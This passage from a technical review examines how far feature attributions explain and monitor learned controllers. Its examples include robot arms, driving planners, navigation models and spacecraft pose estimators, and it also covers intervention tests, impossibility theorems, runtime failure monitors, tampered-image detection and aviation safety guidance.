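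Imprecise calculation does not explain the mismatch. The study calculated the importance scores from 1,000 background samples, and in a separate experiment as few as five kept the error well below the typical spread of the values. The scores were stable estimates of how much each input influenced the actions, but that influence was a poor guide to the effect of losing that input.

Engelhardt and colleagues also found that hiding several inputs together often caused a complete breakdown, even when hiding each one separately had little effect. The average reward can also be misleading. When they hid the angle of the swimmer's front segment, some runs went very well, others came to a standstill, and few were near the average.

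*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) extended closed-loop deletion to separate phases of a task. Kim and Park divided a successful robot-arm run into phases at the points where the arm's movements changed. They replaced one type of input, such as the wrist camera or the instruction, during selected phases and let the robot act until the run ended. Each new observation came from the altered situation, so early errors could grow or disappear.

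In 25 of 30 simulated tasks, the most important type of input changed between phases. The closed-loop measure of importance identified the inputs needed for success more faithfully than the immediate change in the robot's actions did. Some inputs could also replace each other across phases. For such pairs, losing the earlier input made the later one about 3.3 times as valuable, so a test that removed only the later input would have underestimated its value.

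### Retraining without an input

Hiding an input can give a network a combination of readings that did not occur in training. If a hopper's measured torso angle stays constant while its body tilts, its readings contradict each other, and it may fall because of the contradiction. Retraining avoids this problem because a new network learns the task without the input from the start.

Engelhardt and colleagues retrained the hopper's controller once for each of its 11 inputs, with that input always set to zero. The original controller scored about 3,660 with all its inputs. For eight of the inputs, the retrained controllers scored around 3,000 or more, although hiding those inputs from the original controller had severely impaired its performance. The exceptions were the angles of the torso and thigh and the rotation speed of the foot. Most inputs were therefore essential to the original controller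 but not to the task.

As with the quadruped, retraining is therefore better evidence of which sensors a task needs than of whether an attribution for the original network is right. It also requires a full training run for each input or group of inputs tested.

### Matched interventions

A matched intervention tests the original network by changing one feature of its situation and comparing the effect with that of a similar change elsewhere. PilotNet's pixel-shifting test nearly did this, but lacked a comparison region of the same size. Ideally, the altered situation could also occur in reality.

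Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, distinguished three kinds of intervention on a game-playing agent. A distortion, such as blurring a patch, changes pixels but not the game's state. A semantics-preserving intervention, such as reflecting the whole scene, changes the game's state but preserves the concept of interest. A "fat-hand" intervention accidentally changes other relevant things, as moving the player might. Most saliency methods rely on distortions, which produce images the game could never display.

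A survey by Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, in 11 papers, that relied on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three had further experimental support. One paper, for instance, used a map of a diving game to claim that the agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues objected that no experiment could clearly refute such a claim.

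They then turned three claims of their own into predictions and tested them with ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers edit the game state directly. They computed three kinds of saliency map for the agent, a network trained by reinforcement learning.

The first claim concerned Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. The map highlighted a tunnel through the wall, which seemed to support a well-known idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the wall sideways. Instead, it weakened when they moved the wall left and strengthened when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle too did not restore the original pattern.

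The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. Because the displayed score was often highlighted, Atrey and colleagues tested whether the agent used it to choose its route. They fixed the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, with 50 runs for each change. The changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, so the score did affect its behaviour. But the highlighting hardly changed, and its differences correlated only weakly with the differences in reward (0.04 to 0.27), so it didn't show when the score mattered or how much.

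The last claim was that the agent watched nearby enemies to avoid them. In 1,000 recorded frames, one of the five enemies tended to be highlighted more when it was closer, an effect that was modest but statistically clear. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations between distance and highlighting were all between −0.06 and 0.04.

The claims about tunnels and nearby enemies therefore failed, and the claim about the score was only partly supported. However, the Breakout and enemy tests measured only what the maps highlighted, so they don't show whether the agent aimed at tunnels or avoided enemies. Huber and colleagues point out that a claim may fail because the map was unfaithful or because people misread it. Measuring the agent's behaviour under the same interventions would help to distinguish these explanations.

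An intervention can also uncover a fault directly. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft and normally begins by chopping down a tree. They suspected that it recognised trees by superficial cues, so they placed a villager in brown clothes under tree leaves and kept him there. In about 30 per cent of episodes, the agent punched the villager as it would a tree trunk and killed him.

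The same study shows that such tests need many runs, because VPT samples its actions from a probability distribution. Offered a tree and a block of valuable ore, it chose the tree in one run and the ore in the next. Another odd behaviour appeared on the first attempt and then did not recur for more than 500 episodes.

### An audit of eight navigation models

The largest recent test of this kind covers robots that follow written directions. *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, November 2026) introduces LandmarkVLN, a set of 7,228 samples from two collections of indoor routes. Each sample contains an instruction, a phrase that names one object on the route, the current camera image and four earlier ones, the object's outline in the images where it is visible, and a reference action. The paper tests eight released models that turn images and instructions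 into movements.

In the first analysis, they computed attributions from the models' attention weights, gradients and the product of the two. They counted the landmark as located if its outline contained more attribution than at least 95 per cent of copies of the outline shifted elsewhere in the image. They compared how often this happened when the model's action was acceptable and when it was not. Six of the models use past images as well as the current one, so for those models they analysed the current image, the past images and both together. With three attribution methods, this made 60 comparisons.

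Only two of the 60 comparisons showed a statistically supported positive link between locating the landmark and acting acceptably. Both involved StreamVLN, and the differences were small (4.6 and 4.1 percentage points). In several other comparisons, the link was significantly negative. For some models, switching to another attribution method reversed the direction of the link.

The attributions located the landmark in 11 to 65 per cent of samples, depending on the model and method, compared with roughly 5 per cent expected by chance. A model can often choose well without using the landmark, because going straight down a corridor can be right whatever the instruction names. A weak link between locating the landmark and choosing an acceptable action is therefore poor evidence that the attributions are unfaithful.

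The second analysis tested the landmark's influence directly. Sun and colleagues replaced the landmark with a flat patch in the average colour of the rest of the image and measured how much the model's output changed. They repeated this for a region of the same shape elsewhere in the image and subtracted the second change from the first. To check that the models used their cameras at all, they also replaced whole images with a flat colour.

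Flattening whole images changed the output in all 23 configurations of model, output type and image set. Editing the landmark had a larger average effect than editing the matched region in only six of them. Without this comparison, any effect of the landmark edit might have looked like evidence that a model used the landmark.

Sun and colleagues caution that the other 17 results do not show that those models ignored their landmarks. A flat patch can leave an object's outline visible, and a model may still infer the object from its surroundings. The matched region can also contain something that matters for steering, such as a doorway. Removing the object from a simulated building and letting the robot finish its route would be a stronger test.

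The last comparison tests faithfulness most directly. If the attributions were faithful to these edits, samples with more attribution on the landmark should also have shown a larger landmark effect. The correlations were positive but very small, from 0.016 to 0.182 with a median of 0.047, so the amount of attribution on the landmark barely helped predict the effect of editing it. Sun and colleagues did not test integrated gradients, so these figures do not apply directly to that method.

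### What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal

Weak results like these might come from poor implementations or unusually complicated networks. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that integrated gradients and Shapley values have a more basic limitation. Both methods satisfy completeness and are linear in the sense that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

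Three braking controllers that use only the closing speed show the problem. The baseline closing speed is 0 metres per second and the actual closing speed is 10. Because there is only one input, completeness alone determines its attribution, which is the command at 10 minus the command at 0.

| Controller | Command at 0 m/s | Command at 10 m/s | Command at 11 m/s | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
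| Rises steadily by 0.05 per m/s | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Rises to 1 at 5 m/s, then falls by 0.1 per m/s | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Rises steadily, but is never below 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The steady controller and the one that peaks at 5 metres per second receive the same attribution, although above that speed the first brakes harder as the car closes in faster and the second brakes less. A positive attribution therefore does not mean that raising the input would raise the output. The steady controller and the one with a minimum command receive different attributions, although they behave identically at every speed above 5 metres per second.

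Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to networks with many inputs, under two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline, or some of the baseline data, lies outside the range of interest. Second, the family of possible networks can combine any behaviour near the current input with simple piecewise linear behaviour farther away. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second assumption.

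Under these assumptions, a network can have any combination of behaviour near the current input and attribution value. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore cannot reliably tell whether a small increase in the input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. For any decision rule, the guaranteed rate of correct detections is no higher than the worst-case rate of false alarms, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

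This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks than for the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input by up to a tenth of its range would raise the output, and whether the output depended noticeably on that input. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients were sometimes much better on tables of measurements, which most resemble a controller's sensor readings, but every method was close to guessing on images.

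The attributions are still correct under the theorem. An attribution of 0.5 means that the steady controller brakes 0.5 harder than at the baseline, but it is a mistake to use that comparison to predict the effect of a small change near the current state. The gradient predicts that effect if the change is small enough, and in a linear network all of these methods do.

The theorem does not apply to direct testing, because direct testing uses the network's outputs at the changed inputs as well as the attribution. Running the three controllers at 11 metres per second shows which one eases off. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the output cannot change faster than some known rate, enough random trials will detect a dependence with a probability as close to 1 as required. In their example, if a 5 per cent change in ten inputs can move the output by more than 1 per cent, about 20,000 runs give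 a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so exhaustive testing is impractical for a camera image.

When inputs carry overlapping information, as closing speed and its square do, networks can perform equally well while relying on different inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of all the inputs can then be both faithful to each network and stable across them. So if retraining a controller changes how an attribution method ranks related inputs, the method may still be working correctly. Training can also alter a network's attributions while leaving its outputs unchanged.

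### Attributions as hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might have learned but cannot explain its behaviour by themselves. This exploratory use is also the best reply to the impossibility theorems, because a controller with a camera has too many possible interventions to try them all, and an attribution can suggest which to try first. For example, one heat map linked a driving network's decision to a green reflection, which led researchers to the red circles that disrupted more than a quarter of its decisions. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still use saliency maps for learned agents mainly for exploration.

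How well attributions identify which inputs to test first depends on the system. In five of the six tasks that Engelhardt and colleagues studied, testing inputs in order of attributed importance would have found damaging ones sooner than testing them in random order. For the navigation models, where the median correlation was 0.047, the heat maps would have saved little effort. An engineer can check how useful the ranking is by running the same interventions on a few highly ranked inputs and a few chosen at random. A low attribution is a poor reason to leave an input untested, because in fragile tasks such inputs can be essential.

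Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each hypothesis in three parts: what the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned from it, and what behaviour should follow. For a self-driving car, the hypothesis might be that the map highlights the brake lights of the car ahead, that the controller has learned to recognise them, and that it therefore brakes earlier when they come on. The engineer can then replay the scene in a simulator with both brake lights off, and again with the lights on but an equally large patch of the lead car's bodywork darkened. If the hypothesis is right, the self-driving car should brake later only in the run with the lights off.

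## Using attributions to warn of errors during operation

Engineers can also use attributions to warn of errors while a machine is running. A runtime monitor computes an attribution for each decision, reduces it to a number and raises an alarm when that number is unusual. The alarm might trigger a safe stop or alert a human driver to take over. The attribution doesn't have to be faithful, as long as its pattern changes before failures. The monitor's usefulness depends on how many failures it predicts and how many false alarms it raises.

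### Heat maps as a warning signal

*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports that a network trained to predict PilotNet's steering errors was more accurate when given saliency maps than when given camera images. Training such a network requires examples of the errors, but the monitor that Stocco, Nunes and colleagues developed in *ThirdEye* (2022) needs only recordings of normal driving.

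ThirdEye's "attention maps" consist of gradients, not attention weights. For each camera image, the SmoothGrad algorithm makes 20 noisy copies, computes the gradient of the steering angle with respect to every pixel in each copy, and averages the results. The researchers tried three ways of reducing the map to a score: its average value, the change in that average since the previous frame, and the error when a network trained on maps from normal driving compresses and reconstructs it. The monitor takes the highest score in each one-second window and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5 per cent of windows in normal driving would exceed it.

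ThirdEye was tested in a closed-loop simulator, where NVIDIA's DAVE-2 network steered a car at 30 miles per hour. The test covered 349 failures in which the car left the road, some in bad weather or darkness and others caused by faults deliberately introduced into the network's training. ThirdEye's score based on change predicted 98 per cent of them three seconds ahead. SelfOracle, a monitor that checks only whether the camera image looks unusual, predicted 75 per cent.

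The false alarms would be a serious problem in a real car. A rate of 5 per cent per one-second window means 180 false alarms in an hour of normal driving. In the test, 44 per cent of alarms were correct, but the share would be far lower on real roads, where failures are much rarer.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ThirdEye with a simpler warning sign, disagreement within a deep ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. If their steering commands differ widely, their training probably did not cover the situation well. The table gives averages over 265 failures in the same simulator. The F3 score combines the other two columns and gives more weight to predicting failures than to avoiding false alarms.

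| Monitor | Failures predicted | Alarms that were correct | F3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 94 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 90 |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 66 |

ThirdEye was also about 105 times slower than the ensembles. The comparison somewhat favours the ensembles, because Grewal and colleagues tried many of them on the same failures and reported the best. Even so, an ensemble of five networks, which took 2.5 milliseconds per image, did much better than ThirdEye.

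### Measuring how a planner distributes its reliance

In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied planners that take images from six cameras and output a trajectory for the next few seconds. They suspected that a plan is riskier when it depends heavily on a small part of the images.

Their attribution method searches for the image regions that matter most to the plan. It divides the six images into small patches and scores a set of patches S in two ways. If S contains the important evidence, hiding everything else should leave the plan almost unchanged, and hiding S should change it a great deal. The combined score is

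F(S) = a × (change in plan when S is hidden) − b × (change in plan when only S is visible)

where a and b are weights. The search starts with groups of neighbouring patches and repeatedly adds the group that raises F the most. It then ranks the patches within each group in the same way. Each patch's attribution is the amount it added to F when the search selected it.

Three statistics then summarise the map. Let p be the share of the total absolute attribution at one pixel, and m_c the share that falls in camera c. The first statistic is entropy, which measures how widely the attribution spreads over all the pixels:

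H = −Σ p log p

H is 0 when all the attribution falls on one pixel and log N when it is spread evenly over N pixels. In the even case, halving N lowers H by log 2, or about 0.69.

The second is the spatial variance within each camera's image:

V = Σ_c m_c × (weighted mean squared distance from the centre of attribution in camera c)

V is small when each camera's attribution forms a tight cluster. Two distant clusters in one image can give a low H and a high V, so the two statistics are not interchangeable.

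The third is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. For six cameras it is

G = Σ_c Σ_c′ |m_c − m_c′| / 12

G is 0 if every camera has an equal share of the attribution and 0.83 if one camera has all of it. If the front camera has half and the other five have a tenth each, G is 0.33.

Yang and colleagues expected low entropy, low variance and a high Gini coefficient to signal danger. Stocco and colleagues had expected the opposite pattern, with attention more scattered before a failure. The two studies used different networks and attribution methods, so both could be right, but an engineer can't assume which pattern signals danger in a new controller.

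### What an AUROC of 0.77 means

Yang and colleagues tested three planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, on 150 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They counted a collision if the planned path overlapped an obstacle at any point. They combined the three statistics into one risk score using logistic regression, which converts several inputs into a probability.

They measured the quality of this score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of collisions caught against the share of safe plans wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen colliding plan scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Suppose two colliding plans score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe plans score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The colliding plan scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is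 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect ones give 1.

| Information used to predict collisions | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of objects in the scene | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Ten other facts about the scene | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Attribution statistics | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Attribution statistics and the ten facts | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Attribution statistics from RISE | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

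The first row uses the number of visible objects, their spread within each image and their imbalance across cameras to test whether the attribution statistics merely reflect crowded scenes. They evidently reflect more than that. When the researchers fitted the regression on 80 per cent of the scenes and tested it on the remaining, unseen scenes, the average AUROC was again about 0.77.

RISE, an attribution method that hides random parts of the images, had an average AUROC of 0.67. The signal therefore does not depend entirely on the region search, although much of its strength does.

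The second row is a less convincing comparison. The ten facts include the car's speed, the number of objects within 5 metres and the number of approaching vehicles. For GenAD, they score 0.48 together, although speed alone scores 0.65. A regression that fits its data well should not score so much lower than one of its own inputs, so the row probably understates how predictive these facts are.

### How many false alarms

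An AUROC does not determine the number of false alarms, which also depends on the alarm threshold and on how often collisions occur. For illustration, suppose that 1 per cent of plans lead to a collision, so 10,000 plans include 100 collisions. Suppose also that the risk scores of safe and colliding plans follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.77 then gives these results:

| Collisions caught | Safe plans flagged | False alarms in 10,000 plans | False alarms per collision caught |
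|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 5,880 | 65 |
| 70% | 30% | 2,980 | 43 |
| 20% | 3% | 290 | 15 |

With the middle threshold, the monitor catches 70 collisions, misses 30 and raises 2,980 false alarms. If the car makes two plans per second, 10,000 plans take about 83 minutes, so the monitor raises a false alarm roughly every 1.7 seconds. Many would come one after another and merge into one longer warning, but no driver would keep responding to them. If only one plan in a thousand led to a collision, the same threshold would give about 430 false alarms for each collision caught.

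False alarms can also make an automatic response harmful. *Centaur* (2025) tested several measures of a driving planner's uncertainty, and the best one identified 62.8 per cent of the frames where the planner would fail. Switching to a fallback planner whenever uncertainty was high lowered the overall driving score, whichever measure was used.

A modest AUROC is more useful for choosing which recordings to inspect, because a false alarm wastes only a reviewer's time. Yang and colleagues also used their statistics to predict trajectory error, the average distance between the planned path and the one the recorded car took. Flagging the tenth of plans ranked riskiest found 40 to 42 per cent of the tenth with the largest errors, about four times as many as random selection would.

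### Recorded driving, correlation and computing time

The planners in this study received recorded images and never controlled a car. In a closed loop, a planner might correct a plan that leads to a collision half a second later, or a small error might grow until the car left its lane. The results therefore do not show how many real collisions the monitor would predict, or how early.

The link between concentrated attribution and collisions may also be indirect. A vehicle close ahead could receive most of the attribution and also make a collision more likely. Training the planner to rely more evenly on its inputs would then change the attribution statistics without making the car safer. To test for a causal effect, engineers could train two versions of a planner that differ mainly in how evenly they rely on their inputs, and compare their collision rates in a simulator.

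The region search is currently too slow for live use. It takes 174 seconds per decision for GenAD, 268 for BridgeAD and 1,270 for UniAD. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover about 3.5 kilometres during the fastest of these searches. By comparison, the robot monitors timed in *ReAP* (2026) take between about 10 and 780 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues suggest that gradient-based attribution could be fast enough, but it is unknown whether it would give an equally strong signal.

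### Information the car already has

Monitors can also read a network's internal activations instead of computing attributions. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) reports that monitors of this kind did best in a comparison on 600 robot runs. Its own method reached an AUROC of 0.909 for distinguishing failed runs from successful ones, without any failed runs in its training data.

However, a good AUROC is not enough to justify looking inside the network, as Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) show in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They monitored VAD, another planner tested on nuScenes, and tried to predict when its average trajectory error would exceed 2 metres. A monitor that used VAD's internal activations had an AUROC of 0.868, while one that used only 24 numbers describing the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. Adding the activations to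 those 24 numbers produced no clear improvement.

A planned path can help predict trajectory error simply because the error is calculated from it. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test for outcomes that also depend on information missing from the 24 numbers, such as how close the car would come to other road users. The activations still did not detectably improve the predictions.

Yang and colleagues left the planned path out of their comparisons because it is closely tied to the outcomes they were predicting. That makes sense for a study of whether attributions contain information about risk. But a monitor in a car can read the planned path with little extra computation, so attributions are worth computing only if they improve on that information. Advani and colleagues did not test attributions, and they used a different planner and main outcome, so we still don't know whether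 attributions add anything. An engineer can find out for a particular controller by fitting one monitor with the attribution statistics and one without, then comparing them on new scenes.

### Detecting tampered images on a spacecraft

A monitor can also look for signs of deliberate interference. Wang, Aouf and colleagues studied a spacecraft that uses a camera to approach a satellite (*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, 2023). A network estimates the satellite's relative position and orientation from each image, and a guidance program uses the estimate to steer.

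An attacker who can alter the images can mislead the network with changes too faint for a person to notice. The attack in this study moves every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction increases the network's error:

x′ = x + ε × sign(slope of the error)

In a simulated approach, attacks that lasted more than 15 frames and began within 30 metres of the satellite usually made the spacecraft miss its target position.

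To detect the attacks, Wang and colleagues computed approximate Shapley values with SHAP. Computing them for every pixel would have taken too long, so they used the 1,000 units of an inner layer instead. The network has nine outputs, which gives 9,000 values per image. They then trained a second network to distinguish the patterns of values for normal and tampered images, using 15,000 examples of each.

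The detector correctly classified 99.21 per cent of simulated frames and 96.29 per cent of real photographs of a model satellite in a laboratory. On the photographs, its accuracy was 100 per cent for strong tampering and 90.44 per cent for the faintest. The 100 per cent figure includes untampered frames, so most of the errors at the faintest level were probably missed attacks rather than false alarms. In the simulated approach, tampering this faint never made the spacecraft miss its target.

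These figures apply to one type of attack, at strengths used in the detector's training. ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024), which summarises the same project, reports that accuracy fell to 80 per cent in a harder test, in which a projector cast the altered pattern onto the model satellite. Wang and colleagues did not compare their detector with one that reads the 1,000 units directly, so the benefit of computing Shapley values is unproven here too.

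The project also tested detectors on a simulated Mars lander that learned to steer from camera images, as *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had done for a drone. When an attack continued until touchdown, the better detector was 97.89 per cent accurate. When the attack stopped after 30 time steps, accuracy fell to 92.92 per cent. By then the lander was in states it had not encountered in training, so the detector had to distinguish unfamiliar but genuine images from tampered ones. Any monitor that looks for unusual patterns has this problem in a closed loop, because one error can make everything after it look unusual.

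### Explaining an alarm

Attribution can also help after another monitor has raised an alarm, when computing time matters less. *RAPT* (2026) describes a monitor for humanoid robots that predicts the robot's observations and raises an alarm when the actual ones are too improbable. The monitor then applies integrated gradients to its improbability score over a window of recent observations. This shows which sensor readings contributed most to the alarm and when they began to depart from normal. An engineer could use this to find a failing joint sensor, for example. But the attributions explain the alarm, not the controller's actions, so the engineer would need a separate test to find out whether the controller responded badly to the faulty reading.

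## What attributions can contribute to justified trust

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim might be that a car can drive itself on motorways in daylight without unreasonable risk. Attributions cannot support a claim that broad, because they describe how the controller's commands depend on its inputs, not what the car does next. They can help support narrower claims about what the controller relies on, if engineers add other kinds of evidence.

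### Four claims about what a controller relies on

| Claim | What an attribution contributes | Further evidence needed | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller uses a required input, such as a cyclist's position | A clear contribution, compared with the same scene without the cyclist | Closed-loop runs with the cyclist moved or removed, and with an equal change elsewhere | The commands are the same wherever the cyclist is |
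| It does not use a forbidden input, such as a roadside advertisement | Contributions near zero from several baselines | Changes to the input over its full range, alone and together with related inputs | The command changes by more than a tolerance fixed in advance |
| Its reliance on an input is stable across conditions | Similar contributions by day, at night and in rain | The same interventions in every condition, including emergencies | The input's effect disappears or reverses in one condition |
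| Engineers have found the cause of a failure | A candidate cause | A repeat of the failure with only the suspected cause changed, then a repair tested on new scenes | The failure continues without the suspected cause |

The first claim can be false even when the car passes every test. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case on a real car. Its planner scores candidate trajectories by how closely they resemble human driving and selects the best. The researchers replaced the final layer with two new ones. The first scores named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and the second rates each trajectory from those scores alone. This design also aims to show what a decision depended on, though it is not an attribution method.

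On a closed course, the car stopped safely for a cyclist in every test, yet the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. A later analysis found that the planner had no suitable input features for cyclists. The trajectories it chose would have hit the cyclist, but a separate rule-based system had stopped the car each time.

A safety case might assume that the planner and the rule-based system each miss one cyclist in 1,000 and fail independently, so that both miss only one in a million. If the planner in fact misses every cyclist, the car misses one in 1,000, which is a thousand times the assumed rate. A few dozen test runs would probably show no misses in either case.

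The low concept reading was only a clue, because the concept classifier was weak. Its average precision was 23 per cent, so most of the scenes it assigned to a typical concept did not belong there, and it missed about a quarter of those that did. The conclusive evidence came from checking the planner's inputs and chosen trajectories.

The claim that a controller ignores an input is harder to support, because it covers every scene. Suppose an engineer alters the advertisement in 300 randomly chosen scenes and the command never changes. The advertisement could still matter in 1 per cent of scenes, since a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time. Zero attributions in the same scenes add little evidence, because saturation or an unsuitable baseline can produce them even when the input matters.

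If the forbidden input is a separate sensor reading, the engineer can remove it and retrain the controller, which rules out direct reliance on it. The new controller may still get the same information from other inputs. For example, a network without the car's map position can learn to recognise a street from its buildings.

A controller's reliance on each sensor should sometimes change with conditions. In fog, a car should rely less on its camera and more on its radar. Engineers therefore need to write down the pattern they expect in each condition before they compute anything. For example, they might expect the brake lights of the car ahead to make the controller brake at least 0.3 seconds earlier, both by day and at night. A shift in attribution between two sensors that measure the same thing does not refute such a claim, although it may matter if one of them fails.

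Kenny and colleagues' tests also show how much a diagnosis can establish. The car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. But the probability of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place with a similar concept reading, which refuted the driver's explanation.

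The diagnosis remained incomplete because nobody identified what in the scene resembled a stopped vehicle. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot explain why the network assigns a scene to a concept. To complete the diagnosis, an engineer would have to find the vehicle-like feature, remove it and see whether the car drives on.

In another test, the car stopped near parked vehicles just before a passenger pick-up area. The driver suspected that the pick-up area was the cause, while the explanation attributed the stop to the vehicles. When the driver moved the car away from the vehicles, it set off again, as the explanation predicted. But this also changed the car's position relative to everything else, so moving the parked vehicles instead would have been a cleaner test.

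### Why one bad result outweighs many good ones

A controller that relies on a wrong cue can still produce sensible attributions in most scenes, because the wrong cue is often absent or agrees with the right one. Suppose an engineer thinks a controller is equally likely to be sound or to have such a dangerous dependence. Suppose the attribution map looks sensible in 95 per cent of scenes if the controller is sound and in 90 per cent if it is faulty. Each sensible-looking map then multiplies the odds that the controller is sound by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. After 20 such maps, the probability that it is sound rises from 50 to only 75 per cent.

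Even that estimate is too generous, because it treats the maps as independent when all twenty come from one method and share its weaknesses. If the method highlights vehicles regardless of what the network has learned, both kinds of controller are equally likely to produce sensible maps, and even a thousand such maps would leave the probability at 50 per cent.

A successful intervention changes the odds much more. Suppose that altering the suspected cue changes the action in 60 per cent of tests on a faulty controller but, because of test errors, in 1 per cent of tests on a sound one. If the action changes in a single test, the probability that the controller is sound falls from 50 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

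The claim that a controller relies on the right cues throughout its operating conditions is also easier to refute than to confirm, because it covers every scene and one verified exception refutes it. The red circles that disrupted more than a quarter of a driving network's decisions were one such exception.

An odd-looking attribution map is weaker evidence of a fault in the controller until an intervention confirms it, because the attribution method may be wrong. The wrong cue also has to matter for the stated use. A classifier that recognises wolves by the snow around them is unsafe to rely on in summer, but the same weakness may be harmless where there is always snow. If engineers retrain the controller to remove the fault, they have to repeat the tests it passed before, because the new network may have different faults.

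Selective reporting can further weaken the evidence that good maps provide. If an engineer computes 1,000 maps and shows only the 12 most convincing, those 12 may not be typical. Reviewers should ask the engineer to choose the scenes in advance and report all the results, including those that nobody could interpret.

### Claims that need other kinds of evidence

Closed-loop testing can show whether a car stops before it reaches a pedestrian, which an attribution for one decision cannot. It can also reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. However, as in the cyclist case, it does not always show which component prevented an accident.

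A claim about how often accidents happen needs operating data. If accidents of some kind occur at a constant average rate and none has happened in n miles, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit for that rate is about 3/n per mile. To show that the rate is below one in 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without such an accident. Attributions cannot replace this driving, because they contain no information about how often each situation arises.

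Near misses happen more often than accidents, so they give earlier but less direct evidence. A European Commission presentation in October 2026 reported tests of simple warning measures on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision, neither of which requires access to a neural network, distinguished crashes from normal driving with AUROCs of 0.883 and 0.832 respectively.

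Formal verification can support claims about every state in a region. The small braking controller from earlier sections applies full braking whenever its score, 0.1v − 0.02d, is at least 1. If the closing speed v is at least 20 metres per second and the gap d is at most 20 metres, the score is at least

0.1 × 20 − 0.02 × 20 = 1.6

The brake is therefore fully on in every such state. Attributions for a thousand of these states could describe why the brake is on in each one, but they could not rule out an exception at a state in between.

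The proof covers only the command, and a car that brakes fully can still hit the vehicle ahead. A proof that no collision occurs must also model the car's motion, and it is only as reliable as that model. For a camera-based controller, even stating the property is difficult, because no formula describes every image that contains a pedestrian.

Attributions can help an engineer choose which conditions to test or which regions to verify, but a claim about the controller's behavior still needs the test or the proof.

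### What aviation rules ask

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, has published the most detailed of these expectations. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, is guidance and not binding law. Its section on explainability for developers, authorities and accident investigators contains nine objectives:

- **Needs and methods (EXP-01 to EXP-03):** the applicant identifies who needs explanations, what they need them for, and which methods will meet those needs.
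- **Confidence and monitoring (EXP-04 to EXP-08):** the system indicates how confident it is in its output, monitors whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits, and makes the results available for recording.
- **Recording (EXP-09):** the applicant provides a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.

For the second objective, EASA expects explanations to serve at least three goals: strengthening the link between input and output, detecting remaining bias, and showing the absence of unintended behaviour. Attributions are suited to the first two, but they cannot support the third alone because it is a claim about everything the system might do.

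EASA lists saliency maps as one possible method for explaining individual outputs, alongside local approximations and visualisations of a network's activations. It calls the list illustrative and notes that it applies particularly to image-processing networks. The objectives set no minimum score for a saliency map and prescribe no test of its faithfulness, so the applicant has to justify the score and the test.

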